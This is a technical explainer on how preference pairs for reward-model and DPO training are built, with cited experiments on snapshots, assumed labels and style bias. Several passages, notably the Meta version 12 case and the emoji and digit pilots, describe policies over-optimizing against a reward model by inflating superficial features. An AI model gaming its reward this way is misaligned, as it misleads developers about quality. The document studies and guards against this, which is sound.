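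The accuracies fall from 74% to 67% as the responses improve. Bai and colleagues take this as a sign that better responses are harder to tell apart. Accuracy also fell as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a pair had to reach. They point out that high-scoring pairs also have closer scores, and that the training data contain fewer excellent responses.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to earlier ones, but the online policies were also trained with about 20% more data and better settings. To control for these differences, Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on the 44,000 base pairs and another on a mixture of the same size, with about 15,000 pairs from each part. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixture.

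This rules out dataset size and training settings as explanations, so the gain must come from which pairs the dataset contained. It does not show how much the snapshots contributed. A third of the mixture was rejection-sampled data, which needs no reinforcement learning. The prompts also differed, because each policy trained on prompts from its own dataset. Bai and colleagues also think the crowdworkers probably got better during the project, in which case the later labels were cleaner.

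The loop did not make the scores fully reliable either. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. Crowdworkers' choices between snapshots did not match these predictions, and a significant part of the mismatch arose because the policy's responses had again moved away from the training data.

### How quickly a reward model goes out of date

Meta used a similar loop for its Llama 2 chat models, described in *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). Annotators wrote a prompt and then compared responses from two variants of the model, sampled at varying temperatures to make them more diverse. The comparisons arrived in weekly batches and totaled over 1.4 million. Before each new round of tuning, the team gathered pairs from the latest version, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses unlike those it was trained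 on. The team also held out 1,000 pairs from every batch as a test set.

A more recent Meta project put numbers on the drop. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 versions of a model that plays characters in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with user engagement as the goal. They retrained the reward model on all the data so far each time a new batch of comparisons arrived, and tested each reward model on every batch from late 2024:

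| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model was 72.5% accurate on its own batch but only 57.2% accurate on the next one, less than a month later. Retraining restored the accuracy each time and never lowered it by more than one percentage point on an older batch. On a second kind of data, from annotators who chatted with the characters live, accuracy on future batches was between 50% and 55%, close to guessing.

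New batches also brought new prompts and new conversations, so accuracy might have fallen somewhat even if the policy had stayed the same. Either way, developers should test the existing reward model on each new batch before retraining it, because once the model has trained on a batch, its accuracy on that batch no longer shows how far it had fallen behind.

The December reward model did about equally well on all four batches, whereas Anthropic's did worse on newer data. This may be because Nie and colleagues took the alternative responses from a pool of policies, or had a model rewrite a response according to experts' instructions. Both methods can keep the two responses in a pair different even as the main policy improves.

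### What to do with the old pairs

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether old pairs are worth keeping. They ran the whole loop four times with small models: a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model in place of people. In each round the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions. The new reward model then trained on one of three datasets:

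- only the latest pairs
- all the pairs so far
- a sample from all rounds, no larger than one round's data.

Training on all the pairs worked best. The fixed-size sample did only slightly better than the latest pairs alone, so most of the benefit of old pairs seems to come from having more data rather than from the mix of versions. All three methods avoided the collapse seen in the first round, when the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. The gains became small after three rounds. The models were tiny and each round added only 1,000 pairs, so extra data probably mattered more than it would in a project with a million comparisons.

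Jin and colleagues found a benefit for DPO as well. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model for several rounds and varied which responses were available for building pairs:

| Responses available | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 48.4% | 47.0% |
| Current round | 66.6% | 55.1% |
| Current and previous round | 70.9% | 55.6% |
| All rounds | 72.5% | 56.0% |

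Keeping all responses, including old ones, raised the raw win rate by 5.9 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 1.0. Much of the gain therefore probably came from longer answers, and the remaining point could be noise. Keeping old responses also provided more candidates to choose from, as in the experiments of Wolf and colleagues.

Touvron and colleagues ran into a problem after leaving old responses out of the training data for the policy, rather than for the reward model. In several rounds, they sampled many responses per prompt, picked the one with the highest score and trained the next policy to imitate it. The third version learned only from the second version's samples and was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. When they added the best samples from all previous rounds, the problem went away and performance improved considerably, although they give no figures.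 The table from Nie and colleagues suggests that a reward model trained on accumulated pairs forgets less. But if the policy stops writing rhyming poems, new pairs sampled from it won't include any, and later reward models will get no new data about them.

### PILAF: building the two versions on purpose

Saved snapshots differ from the current policy in whatever ways training happened to produce. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, instead construct two versions of the policy for the purpose of comparison. One is pushed further in the direction that training has taken so far, and the other is pushed back towards the reference model, the model from which training started. The method works like this:

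1. At each token, compute the logits *h* of the current policy and *h*<sub>ref</sub> of the reference model.
2. To sample from the version pushed forward, use the logits (1 + β)*h* − β*h*<sub>ref</sub>, where β is the strength of the drift penalty, as in DPO.
3. To sample from the version pushed back, use (1 − β)*h* + β*h*<sub>ref</sub>.
4. For half of the pairs, take one response from each of these versions. For the other half, sample the current policy twice.
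5. Have a judge label the pairs, train on them, and repeat with the new policy.

Suppose the next word is either "scatters" or "reflects". The policy gives them logits of 3 and 0, the reference model gives both a logit of 0, and β is 0.1. The policy then writes "scatters" 95.3% of the time, the version pushed forward 96.4% and the version pushed back 93.7%. The shift at each token is small, but it accumulates over a long response.

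The reason for this design is that the training loss and the real goal weight pairs differently. The goal is to maximize the true reward, as people would judge it, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Take two ordinary samples from the policy, and let Δ* be their true margin and Δ the margin between their implicit DPO rewards. The gradient of the goal weights this pair by Δ* − Δ, the error in the policy's implicit margin. The gradient of the loss weights it by

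$$\text{sigmoid}(\Delta^*) - \text{sigmoid}(\Delta) \approx (\Delta^* - \Delta)\, s(\Delta), \qquad s(\Delta) = \text{sigmoid}(\Delta)\,(1 - \text{sigmoid}(\Delta)).$$

The extra factor *s* is 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.105 at a margin of 2. With ordinary sampling, an error therefore counts for less if the policy already separates the two responses widely. The two modified versions produce such pairs more often. In the exact form of the method, which also weights the prompts, a pair's weight relative to ordinary sampling is proportional to

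$$2 + e^{\Delta} + e^{-\Delta} = \frac{1}{s(\Delta)}.$$

A pair with a margin of 2 gets 2.4 times the weight of a pair with a margin of 0, which is just enough to cancel *s*. Reducing the loss then moves the policy in the direction that improves the real goal fastest, apart from an error that is small when Δ* and Δ are close. The practical version is approximate because it works token by token and sets some slow-to-compute normalizing constants to 1.

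Feng and colleagues tested it with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using a Skywork reward model in place of people. In the first round the policy and the reference model are the same, so the method reduces to ordinary sampling. The comparison therefore starts in the second round, from the same policy for every method:

| Source of the pairs | Reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
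|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, sampled twice | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 |
| Current policy against reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 |

The simplest way to compare old and new versions is to pair a response from the current policy with one from the reference model. This kept the policy closest to its starting point but gave the lowest reward, though the method also used a modified loss, so the pairs may not be the only cause. PILAF gave the highest reward, and its policy drifted moderately from the starting point. It matched the final reward of the other methods with about 40% less training, and Feng and colleagues put the reduction in labels and computation at over 40%.

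The saving in labels is the more convincing part. A PILAF pair takes 1.5 times as much compute to sample as an ordinary pair, because half the pairs require running both models. If a developer needs only 60% as many pairs, the compute used for sampling falls by only 10%. Human labels usually cost far more than sampling, so the method could still save money. However, Skywork's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model by design, and human labels may not.

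Feng and colleagues also tested PILAF only with DPO, so it is unclear whether the method helps a separate reward model. Their theory relies on the policy containing its own implicit reward, as it does in DPO, though they outline an extension to reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

### When the newer version nearly always wins

If each version beats its predecessor 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model holds between versions, a version will beat the one from four rounds earlier 84% of the time and the one from seven rounds earlier 94%. A reward model can then be right on 94% of pairs seven rounds apart just by recognizing the newer version's text. If the newer version often ends its responses with an emoji, the reward model may learn to add points for emojis, and the next policy will then use more of them. If that policy's responses win for other reasons, the next set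 of pairs will link emojis to winning even more strongly.

A judge who reads both responses limits the damage, because they won't prefer a wrong answer just because it has an emoji. The risk is much greater when the developer skips the judge and assumes that the newer model's response is better. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* to avoid paying for labels. They train a policy with DPO on pairs ranked by a reward model, sample a response from the policy before and after the update, label the later one as better, and retrain the reward model on these pairs.

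Two formulas from earlier show what such labels can teach. If the newer response always wins, the ideal score is the log-ratio of the new policy to the old one. And if DPO has fully succeeded, that log-ratio is determined by the reward model that ranked the pairs:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r_{\text{old}}(x,y)}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

In the ideal case, the new reward model is therefore the old one with its scores multiplied by 1/β (100 at the setting Shi and colleagues used), so it ranks every pair of responses the same way. Real training falls short of this ideal, so the two models will differ, but the differences can come from accidental patterns in the new policy's responses just as easily as from real improvements.

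Shi and colleagues keep the policy snapshot that wins most often against the old policy, and stop if it wins less than 60% of the time. They also drop any pair in which the older response scores higher by more than one standard deviation. But both precautions rely on scores from the existing reward model, so neither can catch a mistake that this model makes consistently.

The reward model got slightly worse when it was trained only on pairs of old and new responses. It did best when these were mixed with pairs in which both responses came from the initial policy. Its average score on RewardBench then rose from 84.7 to 87.0, almost entirely because its reasoning score rose from 86.4 to 95.7. The score for chat fell by about a point, the score for difficult chat rose by about a point, and the score for safety did not change. Shi and colleagues suggest that reasoning improved because the policy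 was already good at it, which made the comparisons between old and new responses more reliable.

Nie and colleagues report that, across the early versions of Meta's characters, people preferred each new version to the previous one only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time. If the team had labelled every newer response as better, nearly half of the labels would have been wrong. The reward models overstated the progress, estimating the new versions' win rates at 53.6% to 57.6%.

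Two methods from 2026 update the reward model during reinforcement learning. The method in *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) scores each batch of the policy's responses with the current reward model, keeps the prompts that have responses both above and below an estimated baseline, and trains the reward model on those before updating the policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) adds a light update of the reward model after every policy step and gives it the policy's internal states as an extra input. Frequent updates keep the reward model trained on the policy's current responses. However, when the labels come from the reward model's own scores, as in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, the update includes no outside evidence that could correct the model if it rewards emojis.

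Version 12 of Meta's characters shows what the failure can look like. A reward model trained on user conversations scored version 12's responses above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50% to 65%. In a test with real users, engagement per user fell by 2.9%, and the number of people engaging hardly changed. Emoji use had risen sharply in versions 11 and 12. Nie and colleagues blame over-optimization against a reward model that had overfitted to user conversations. They do not trace the emojis to pairs of old and new responses, so the case does not show that such pairs cause the failure.

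### A check and a remedy

The simplest check is to count how often the newer version wins in the labelled pairs, then measure the reward model's accuracy separately on the pairs that the older version won. Suppose the newer response wins 900 of 1,000 held-out pairs. A reward model that is right on 880 of those 900, and on 40 of the 100 that the older response won, has an overall accuracy of 92%, only two percentage points higher than if it always picked the newer response.

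Some of those 100 labels will be mistakes, so several people should label each pair, and only the pairs they agree on should count. When Nie and colleagues used one randomly chosen label per test pair, the usual kind of reward model scored about 59% before training on a new set of comparisons and between 59% and 60% afterwards. On pairs where three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67% to 71%. If the reward model still does badly on pairs where people agree that the older version won, or does much worse on pairs from a single version, it has probably learned to recognize versions.

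Another check compares the reward model's win rate for the new version with the win rate from human judges. If the new version wins 70% of comparisons scored by the reward model but 52% of those judged by people, something other than quality is raising the scores. After version 12, Nie and colleagues decided to keep the reward model's win rate for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. They also compare two reward models trained on different data. The two disagreed about version 12, which was a warning sign; the one trained on internal conversations gave it a win rate of only 43.7%.

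Discarding some of the newer version's wins until each version wins half the time introduces a new error. If the newer version won 95% of the pairs and the developer keeps only one in 19 of those wins, the odds in favour of every newer response fall by a factor of 19. The ideal reward model then subtracts log 19, or 2.94 points, from the score of any response it can identify as the newer version's, even where that response was better.

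It is safer to change which pairs go to the judge, without looking at who wins. The developer can:

- compare neighbouring versions more often than distant ones
- match the best of several responses from an older snapshot with a single response from the current policy, so that the older one has a real chance
- drop pairs whose responses differ greatly in length or number of emojis, as Nie and colleagues do
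- take about half of the new pairs from a single version, as PILAF does.

Nie and colleagues also track such features in chosen and rejected responses throughout training. When they noticed the emojis, they changed the annotation guidelines and the data mix, and emoji use fell over the next three versions.

A better reward model may not correct a habit once it dominates the policy's responses. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, policies that continued from an over-optimized predecessor often failed to recover, even though the reward models had new data. Restarting the policy from the initial model in every round was the most reliable option, but it meant repeating the training each time.

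## Comparing responses from different models

A developer can also get responses of different quality by giving the same prompt to several models. Any later project can reuse these pairs because they don't depend on the current policy. A mix of weak and strong models also produces a wider range of quality than one model usually does.

UltraFeedback, which OpenBMB released in 2023, is the best-known early example. It contains four responses to each of about 60,000 prompts, drawn from a pool of 17 models and rated by GPT-4.

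Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, built a smaller pool for safety, with responses from six models ranging from Alpaca 7B, an early open model, to Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o mini. Six responses make 15 possible pairs, and their main dataset has 63,000 comparisons for roughly 4,300 prompts, or close to 15 per prompt. They used it to train a small model that takes a pair and picks, from 100 written safety rules, five relevant ones on which the two responses differ most. Llama 3 70B then scores both responses on those five rules, and the response with the higher average is preferred.

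Li and colleagues labelled another 1,000 pairs in this way, each with responses from two of the six models picked at random, and used them to fine-tune an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model. Its safety score on RewardBench rose from 92.7 to 95.1, compared with 93.4 when GPT-4 picked the winners directly. But its accuracy fell from 96.4% to 93.2% on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, where the better response is to answer.

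### Which models to pair

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. The site paired models of similar strength more often than others because those results are the most uncertain. After 100 votes, the standard error of a win rate is 5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but 3 points if it is 90%. An even match therefore needs nearly three times as many votes as a 90% match for the same precision.

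The site was built to rank models, but its tendency to pair evenly matched models is also useful for training reward models. Suppose that each of six models beats the next-best one 60% of the time, and that the Bradley-Terry model holds between them. If the developer uses all 15 pairings equally, always picking the stronger model's response gives the right label 71% of the time. If the developer uses only the five pairings between models adjacent in the ranking, this falls to 60%, so recognizing which model wrote each response helps the reward model less. These five pairings still link all six models, so the comparisons cover the full range of model strength.

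Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or company by name. Anyone building training pairs should do the same, since a reward model can easily identify the source of a response that names the model or company behind it.

### Judging each pair or assuming the winner

In all three projects, a person or a model compared or rated the individual responses. It is cheaper to skip the judge and assume that the stronger model always gives the better response, where "stronger" means higher on a leaderboard or just larger. If the stronger model's response is better only 70% of the time, 30% of the assumed labels are wrong.

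Those errors all favour the stronger model, so the developer can't make up for them with more data. When the weaker model correctly explains that air scatters blue light and the stronger one attributes the sky's colour to the sea, the assumed label always marks the sea answer as better. If the errors were random, more data would compensate for them. At a margin of 0, the average push would be 0.2 instead of 0.5, so 100 labels would have the net effect of 40 correct ones.

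By the log-ratio result, adding more pairs would only make the reward model better at detecting the stronger model's text, so it would not correct these errors.

Even with judged labels, a reward model can get 70% of the pairs right by recognizing the stronger model. If it learns to do that first, it will add log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, to the score of every response in that model's style.

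### The same pairs with both kinds of label

*DCRM* tests the two kinds of label on identical pairs, using DPO. The researchers took the 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts and built three types of dataset:

- **Same source:** they sampled five responses from one model and paired the best with the worst, according to an existing reward model.
- **Different sources, judged labels:** they took one response from Gemma 2 9B and one from Mistral 7B, and the reward model picked the winner.
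- **Different sources, assumed labels:** they kept exactly the same pairs but always marked Gemma's response as better.

They trained three small chat models on these datasets. For the third, Gemma 2B, they replaced Gemma 2 9B with Llama 3 8B so that the policy and the source would not belong to the same family. The table gives length-corrected win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. It also includes a dataset from the paper's appendix, for which the researchers took the pair with the widest score gap from five responses by each of the two models.

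| Training pairs | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.6% | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Policy's own responses | 22.4% | 22.8% | 27.0% |
| Mistral 7B only | 15.5% | 19.4% | 23.0% |
| Two models, judged | 14.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |
| Two models, judged, widest gap | 16.2% | 21.7% | 24.4% |
| Two models, assumed | 13.3% | 17.8% or 10.3% | 16.8% |

The paper's main text gives 10.3% for Llama 3.2 with assumed labels, but its appendix gives 17.8% and lists 10.3% for a different pair of source models. It is therefore unclear whether assumed labels left Llama 3.2 a few points above or below its starting level.

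The effect of assumed labels also varied on other tests. Llama 2's raw win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 23.3% to 18.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, Llama 2's score fell from 8.9 to 6.7, but the other two models improved, and Llama 3.2 did slightly better with assumed labels than with judged ones. All three models got worse on MT-Bench, which tests longer conversations. With judged labels, the same pairs improved all three models on all of these chat tests.

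The policy's own responses worked best for Llama 2 and Gemma 2B, while Llama 3.2 did better still with responses from Llama 3 8B (27.8%). But the comparison between one source and two is unclear, because the same-source datasets contain the best and worst of five responses, whereas the basic two-model datasets contain one unselected response from each model. With a similar selection, as in the widest-gap row, two models did better than Mistral alone in all three cases. Mixing sources therefore seems to do little harm if a judge labels the pairs and the developer selects them with equal care.

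The scores also show roughly how serious the wrong labels were. Gemma wrote about 70% of the responses judged better. On average, the chosen response scored higher by 0.0203 with judged labels and by 0.0102 with assumed ones. These figures imply an average gap of about 0.022 in the pairs where Gemma's response was judged better and 0.017 in those where Mistral's was. The assumed labels were therefore wrong on many pairs with a clear difference, as well as on near-ties.

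### Emojis, digits and other habits

The researchers first noticed the problem with assumed labels in a pilot study, when the trained Llama 2 model began using many more emojis. They compared how often each token appeared before and after training. Five of the ten tokens that increased most were emojis, and most of the others were formatting marks, such as those for bold text and bullet points. Many of these tokens were much more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's.

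A second pilot used people as the stronger source, with their solutions to grade-school mathematics problems as the chosen responses and Llama 2's own attempts as the rejected ones. Training on these pairs lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 23.9% to 18.2%. The trained model produced repetitive text full of meaningless calculations, apparently because the human solutions contained more digits than its own.

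The researchers also had GPT-4o mini name the three most prominent differences between the responses in each of 200 pairs. They then calculated the share of these differences that concerned a relevant quality, such as correctness, and favoured the chosen response. For the Llama 2 datasets, this share was 42% for the policy's own responses, 40% for responses from two models with judged labels and 36% for responses from two models with assumed labels. When they compared the trained models' answers with the starting model's in the same way, the shares were 30%, 29% and 19%. The gap between the highest and lowest shares was therefore 6 percentage points in the training pairs and 11 in the trained models' answers.

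### Choosing pairs by reward difference and text difference

The paper's remedy is a ratio that it calls the distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\text{sigmoid}(\Delta r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}.$$

Here Δ*r* is the difference between the two responses' scores under an existing reward model. The edit distance *e* is the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one response into the other, and *p* is the absolute difference between their log-probabilities under the starting policy. A high ratio means that the responses differ a lot in quality but little in text, so they can have fewer irrelevant differences.

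Suppose one pair has a score difference of 0.03, an edit distance of 400 and a log-probability difference of 30, and another has 0.02, 200 and 20. The ratios are 0.0000174 and 0.0000226. The widest-gap rule would pick the first pair, but this rule picks the second because its two responses are much more similar.

Across the datasets, the average ratio had a correlation of 0.59 with the improvement in length-corrected win rate, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone. The researchers then used the ratio to choose one pair per prompt from the existing responses. In the two-model pool, switching from the widest-gap rule to the ratio raised the win rate from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama 2, from 21.7% to 24.5% for Llama 3.2 and from 24.4% to 26.1% for Gemma. The switch made almost no difference to Llama 2 when the pairs came from its own responses, probably because those were already similar.

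Selecting responses by similarity alone worked less well. When the researchers dropped the score difference and picked the most similar responses, Llama 2 reached 14.8%, compared with 22.4% for the full ratio.

Nobody has tested the ratio on a separate reward model. It should help by removing differences in style that the reward model could learn as shortcuts. But Xie and colleagues found that pairs with similar internal representations produce small updates in a reward model, so the model might also learn less from each pair of similar texts. A developer who tries the ratio could combine it with Xie and colleagues' correction.

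### The case for assumed labels

Assumed labels have worked well in some projects. In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), Kim and colleagues used them to train a separate reward model. They sampled responses from LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and put more or better example conversations in some of the prompts. They assumed that a larger model with more and better examples would give the better response. They also filtered out pairs that looked wrong, so they did not rely on model size alone. They then used the reward model to help train a policy.

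The strongest evidence comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which used DPO to further train an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 project. The institute's preference data used responses from models as large as 72 billion parameters and scores from GPT-4o, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took every chosen response from a small model and every rejected response from an even smaller one in the same family, without using a judge. The first column of results shows the average over 11 benchmarks, and the second shows the average over three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

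| Chosen over rejected | Benchmarks | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2 | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 61.1 | 82.0 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 74.7 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | 63.0 | 79.1 |

The pairs from two small Qwen models did as well on the benchmarks as the expensive data. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the assumed labels. When Geng and colleagues used GPT-4o's choices as the labels instead, the average score was slightly lower, at 62.9, so judging every pair brought no overall benefit in this case.

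They attribute this to DPO learning from the difference between two responses, which can move the model beyond the better response in the same direction. They demonstrated this with a trivial quality, the number of bold section headings. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 headings per response on average. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they used DPO to make it prefer three headings to two, the average rose to 81.1, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. When they reversed the labels so that it preferred two headings to three, the average fell to 1.1.

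The heading experiment supports the hypothesis, but it also shows that DPO can amplify a difference in style, such as one extra heading, just as readily as it might amplify a difference in reasoning. If the stronger model in a pair uses slightly more emojis, the trained model may end up using far more than either model in the pair.

### Why two weak models can help a stronger one

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between this direction and the true one. Training a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it, on average, along

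$$\frac{\theta_{\text{chosen}}}{\lVert \theta_{\text{chosen}} \rVert} - \frac{\theta_{\text{rejected}}}{\lVert \theta_{\text{rejected}} \rVert},$$

where the two θs are the directions of the better and the worse teacher. A teacher with 70% accuracy is 54 degrees away from the true direction, and one with 60% accuracy is 72 degrees away. The cosines of these angles are 0.59 and 0.31, so the difference between the teachers has a component of 0.28 towards the truth. This is positive even if the student is already 80% accurate and better than both.

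The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, random mistakes are almost perpendicular to the student's own, so they seldom make the student's errors worse. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student if training stops before the student picks up too many of the teachers' mistakes.

The assumption about random mistakes is the weak point for language models. Models learn from much the same text and often share habits and misconceptions, so the mistakes that distinguish two teachers may well correlate with the student's.

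### Where the assumption breaks down

A model that is better on average can still be worse at something important. Qwen 3B beats Qwen 1.5B on most of the 11 benchmarks but is easier to jailbreak, with an average resistance of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is why training on the pair reduced resistance so much. It can't be the whole explanation, because training on responses from Llama 3B and Llama 1B also reduced resistance, even though Llama 3B resists jailbreaks better than Llama 1B. They think the Tülu 3 prompts may also be partly responsible. A developer who assumes that the stronger model's response is always better should compare the two models separately on each quality that the reward model is supposed to learn.

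The difference in quality between the two models also affects the results. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap in rating grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Choosing the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model made the policy worse than it was before training. In both cases, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen responses as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is harmful when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then discourages good behaviour.

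The rejected responses were also longer on average in all three small-model datasets. In the dataset with chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B and rejected ones from Qwen 0.5B, the rejected responses averaged 1,318 tokens and the chosen ones 777. Geng and colleagues think the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A separate reward model could reject such responses based on the repetition alone.

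The Allen Institute for AI has since used this recipe for its Olmo 3 models, released in November 2025, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. The large difference in size should make the assumed labels more reliable, but it also makes the two sources easier to tell apart.

### How good the chosen response needs to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion from Geng and colleagues, that the quality of the chosen response matters most. They started from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. For each UltraFeedback prompt they used a reward model to sort five responses from best to worst, and then varied one side of the pair at a time. These are the length-corrected win rates, which started at 12.7%:

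| Quality of the response that varies | As rejected, against the best | As chosen, against the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Best | – | 36.5% |
| High | 33.6% | 30.9% |
| Medium | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| Low | 34.5% | 25.8% |
| Worst | 36.5% | – |

Improving the chosen response from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while varying the rejected response changed the result by at most 2.9. A better chosen response also widens the quality gap between the two responses, so Pan and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effects. Better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses were identical.

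They explain this with the log-ratio formula, which also applies to DPO's implicit reward. Making the rejected responses worse often changes the ratio mainly for responses that the chosen source would hardly ever write, and in that case the policy changes little.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Even Pan and colleagues' weakest pairs, low over worst, raised the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%, as Geng and colleagues would expect. Geng and colleagues also found that the quality of the chosen response matters up to a point. Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the Tülu model, helped less as the source of chosen responses than its gap in rating would predict. The benefit of a better source levelled off only once the source was about as good as the policy.

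The choice of benchmarks probably explains much of the remaining difference. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval, where a judge compares chat responses and style strongly affects the result. On their other four benchmarks, which cover knowledge, mathematics, truthfulness and following instructions, raising the quality of the chosen responses from low to best added only about 3 points on average. Geng and colleagues averaged mostly over benchmarks like these four.

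Geng and colleagues' best source, Qwen 3B, had about the same benchmark average as the starting model (57.5 and 57.2), but it was better at chat and scored 63.1 on competition mathematics, where the starting model scored 31.2. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from good chosen responses. The Llama pair is clearer evidence for their hypothesis, because Llama 3B was no better than the starting model at grade-school mathematics (75.7 and 76.0), yet training the model to prefer Llama 3B's responses over Llama 1B's raised its score to 81.5.

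A separate reward model doesn't generate text, so weak chosen responses can't teach it to write badly. But if the pool contains no responses as good as those the policy will eventually produce, the reward model won't be trained to rank responses that good. A pool of small models may be enough to train a good policy with DPO and still be a poor choice for training a reward model that will score a much better policy.

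### Do reward models favour particular models' styles?

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models for this bias, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They used 4,800 responses to 2,400 real user prompts, from a dataset with responses by 24 models. For each of ten language models, they computed how likely each response was under that model, per byte of text, and subtracted the median for the other nine. A high result means the response is unusually typical of that model. They then measured the rank correlation between this result and each reward model's score.

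The average absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model. Squared, that means a language model's style is associated with about 1% of the variation in score ranks. For individual language models, the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, or 4% to 16% of the variation. If the two quantities followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the more typical of two random responses gets the higher score 53% of the time, compared with 64% for a correlation of 0.4.

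Some of this may reflect quality rather than bias. If one model tends to write better responses, text typical of that model should score higher on average, and the study did not control for quality. But the correlations could also understate the effect, because they pool scores from different prompts, which are not directly comparable. The study did not trace the preferences back to the pairs in the training data, though Fein and colleagues point out that Llama, Qwen and Gemma models are common in public preference datasets.

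Even an average of 1% can do harm, because reinforcement learning favors whatever raises the score, and training can change a policy's style much more easily than its reasoning. Fein and colleagues reduced some other biases, such as those related to length, by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. They argue that no such simple correction can work for model style, because it is too entangled with content. It is therefore better to address this bias when building the pairs.

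### Keeping the source from predicting the label

For a separate reward model, the safest way to use a pool of models is to have a judge label every pair, except where a check on a few hundred pairs shows that assumed labels are nearly always right. Each model should supply a fair number of both chosen and rejected responses. The remedies for snapshots also work here, such as pairing responses from sources of similar strength and including pairs from a single source. The developer can also have the stronger model write the poor response on purpose.

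With many models, the developer can check how well the source still predicts the label. Using only the names of the two models in each held-out pair, the developer predicts that the one that won more often in training will win. If this baseline gets 71% of the pairs right and the reward model gets 74%, the reward model may have learned little more than which model tends to win. If the reward model also does no better than chance on pairs that the weaker model won and on pairs from a single model, the developer should change which models are paired before paying for more labels.

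## Producing poor responses on purpose

A developer can also make one response in a pair worse on purpose. The main advantage of using such a degraded response is that, if the method works, the developer already knows which response is worse and doesn't need to have the pair labeled.

These labels can also be more reliable than a judge's. *OS-Oracle* (2025) describes training a critic model to check whether a step in operating a computer is correct. The researchers combined 50,000 correct steps with either 50,000 synthetic wrong steps or 50,000 steps that GPT had labelled as wrong. The synthetic steps produced a clearly better critic. The GPT-labelled steps made it worse than the baseline, which the researchers attribute to noisy labels.

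Degraded responses can also cover failures that sampling rarely produces. A good policy may explain the colour of the sky correctly 999 times in 1,000, so a developer who samples it twice will almost never get one correct explanation and one incorrect one. The reward model must still recognize incorrect explanations, because reinforcement learning may lead the policy to produce them if they score well.

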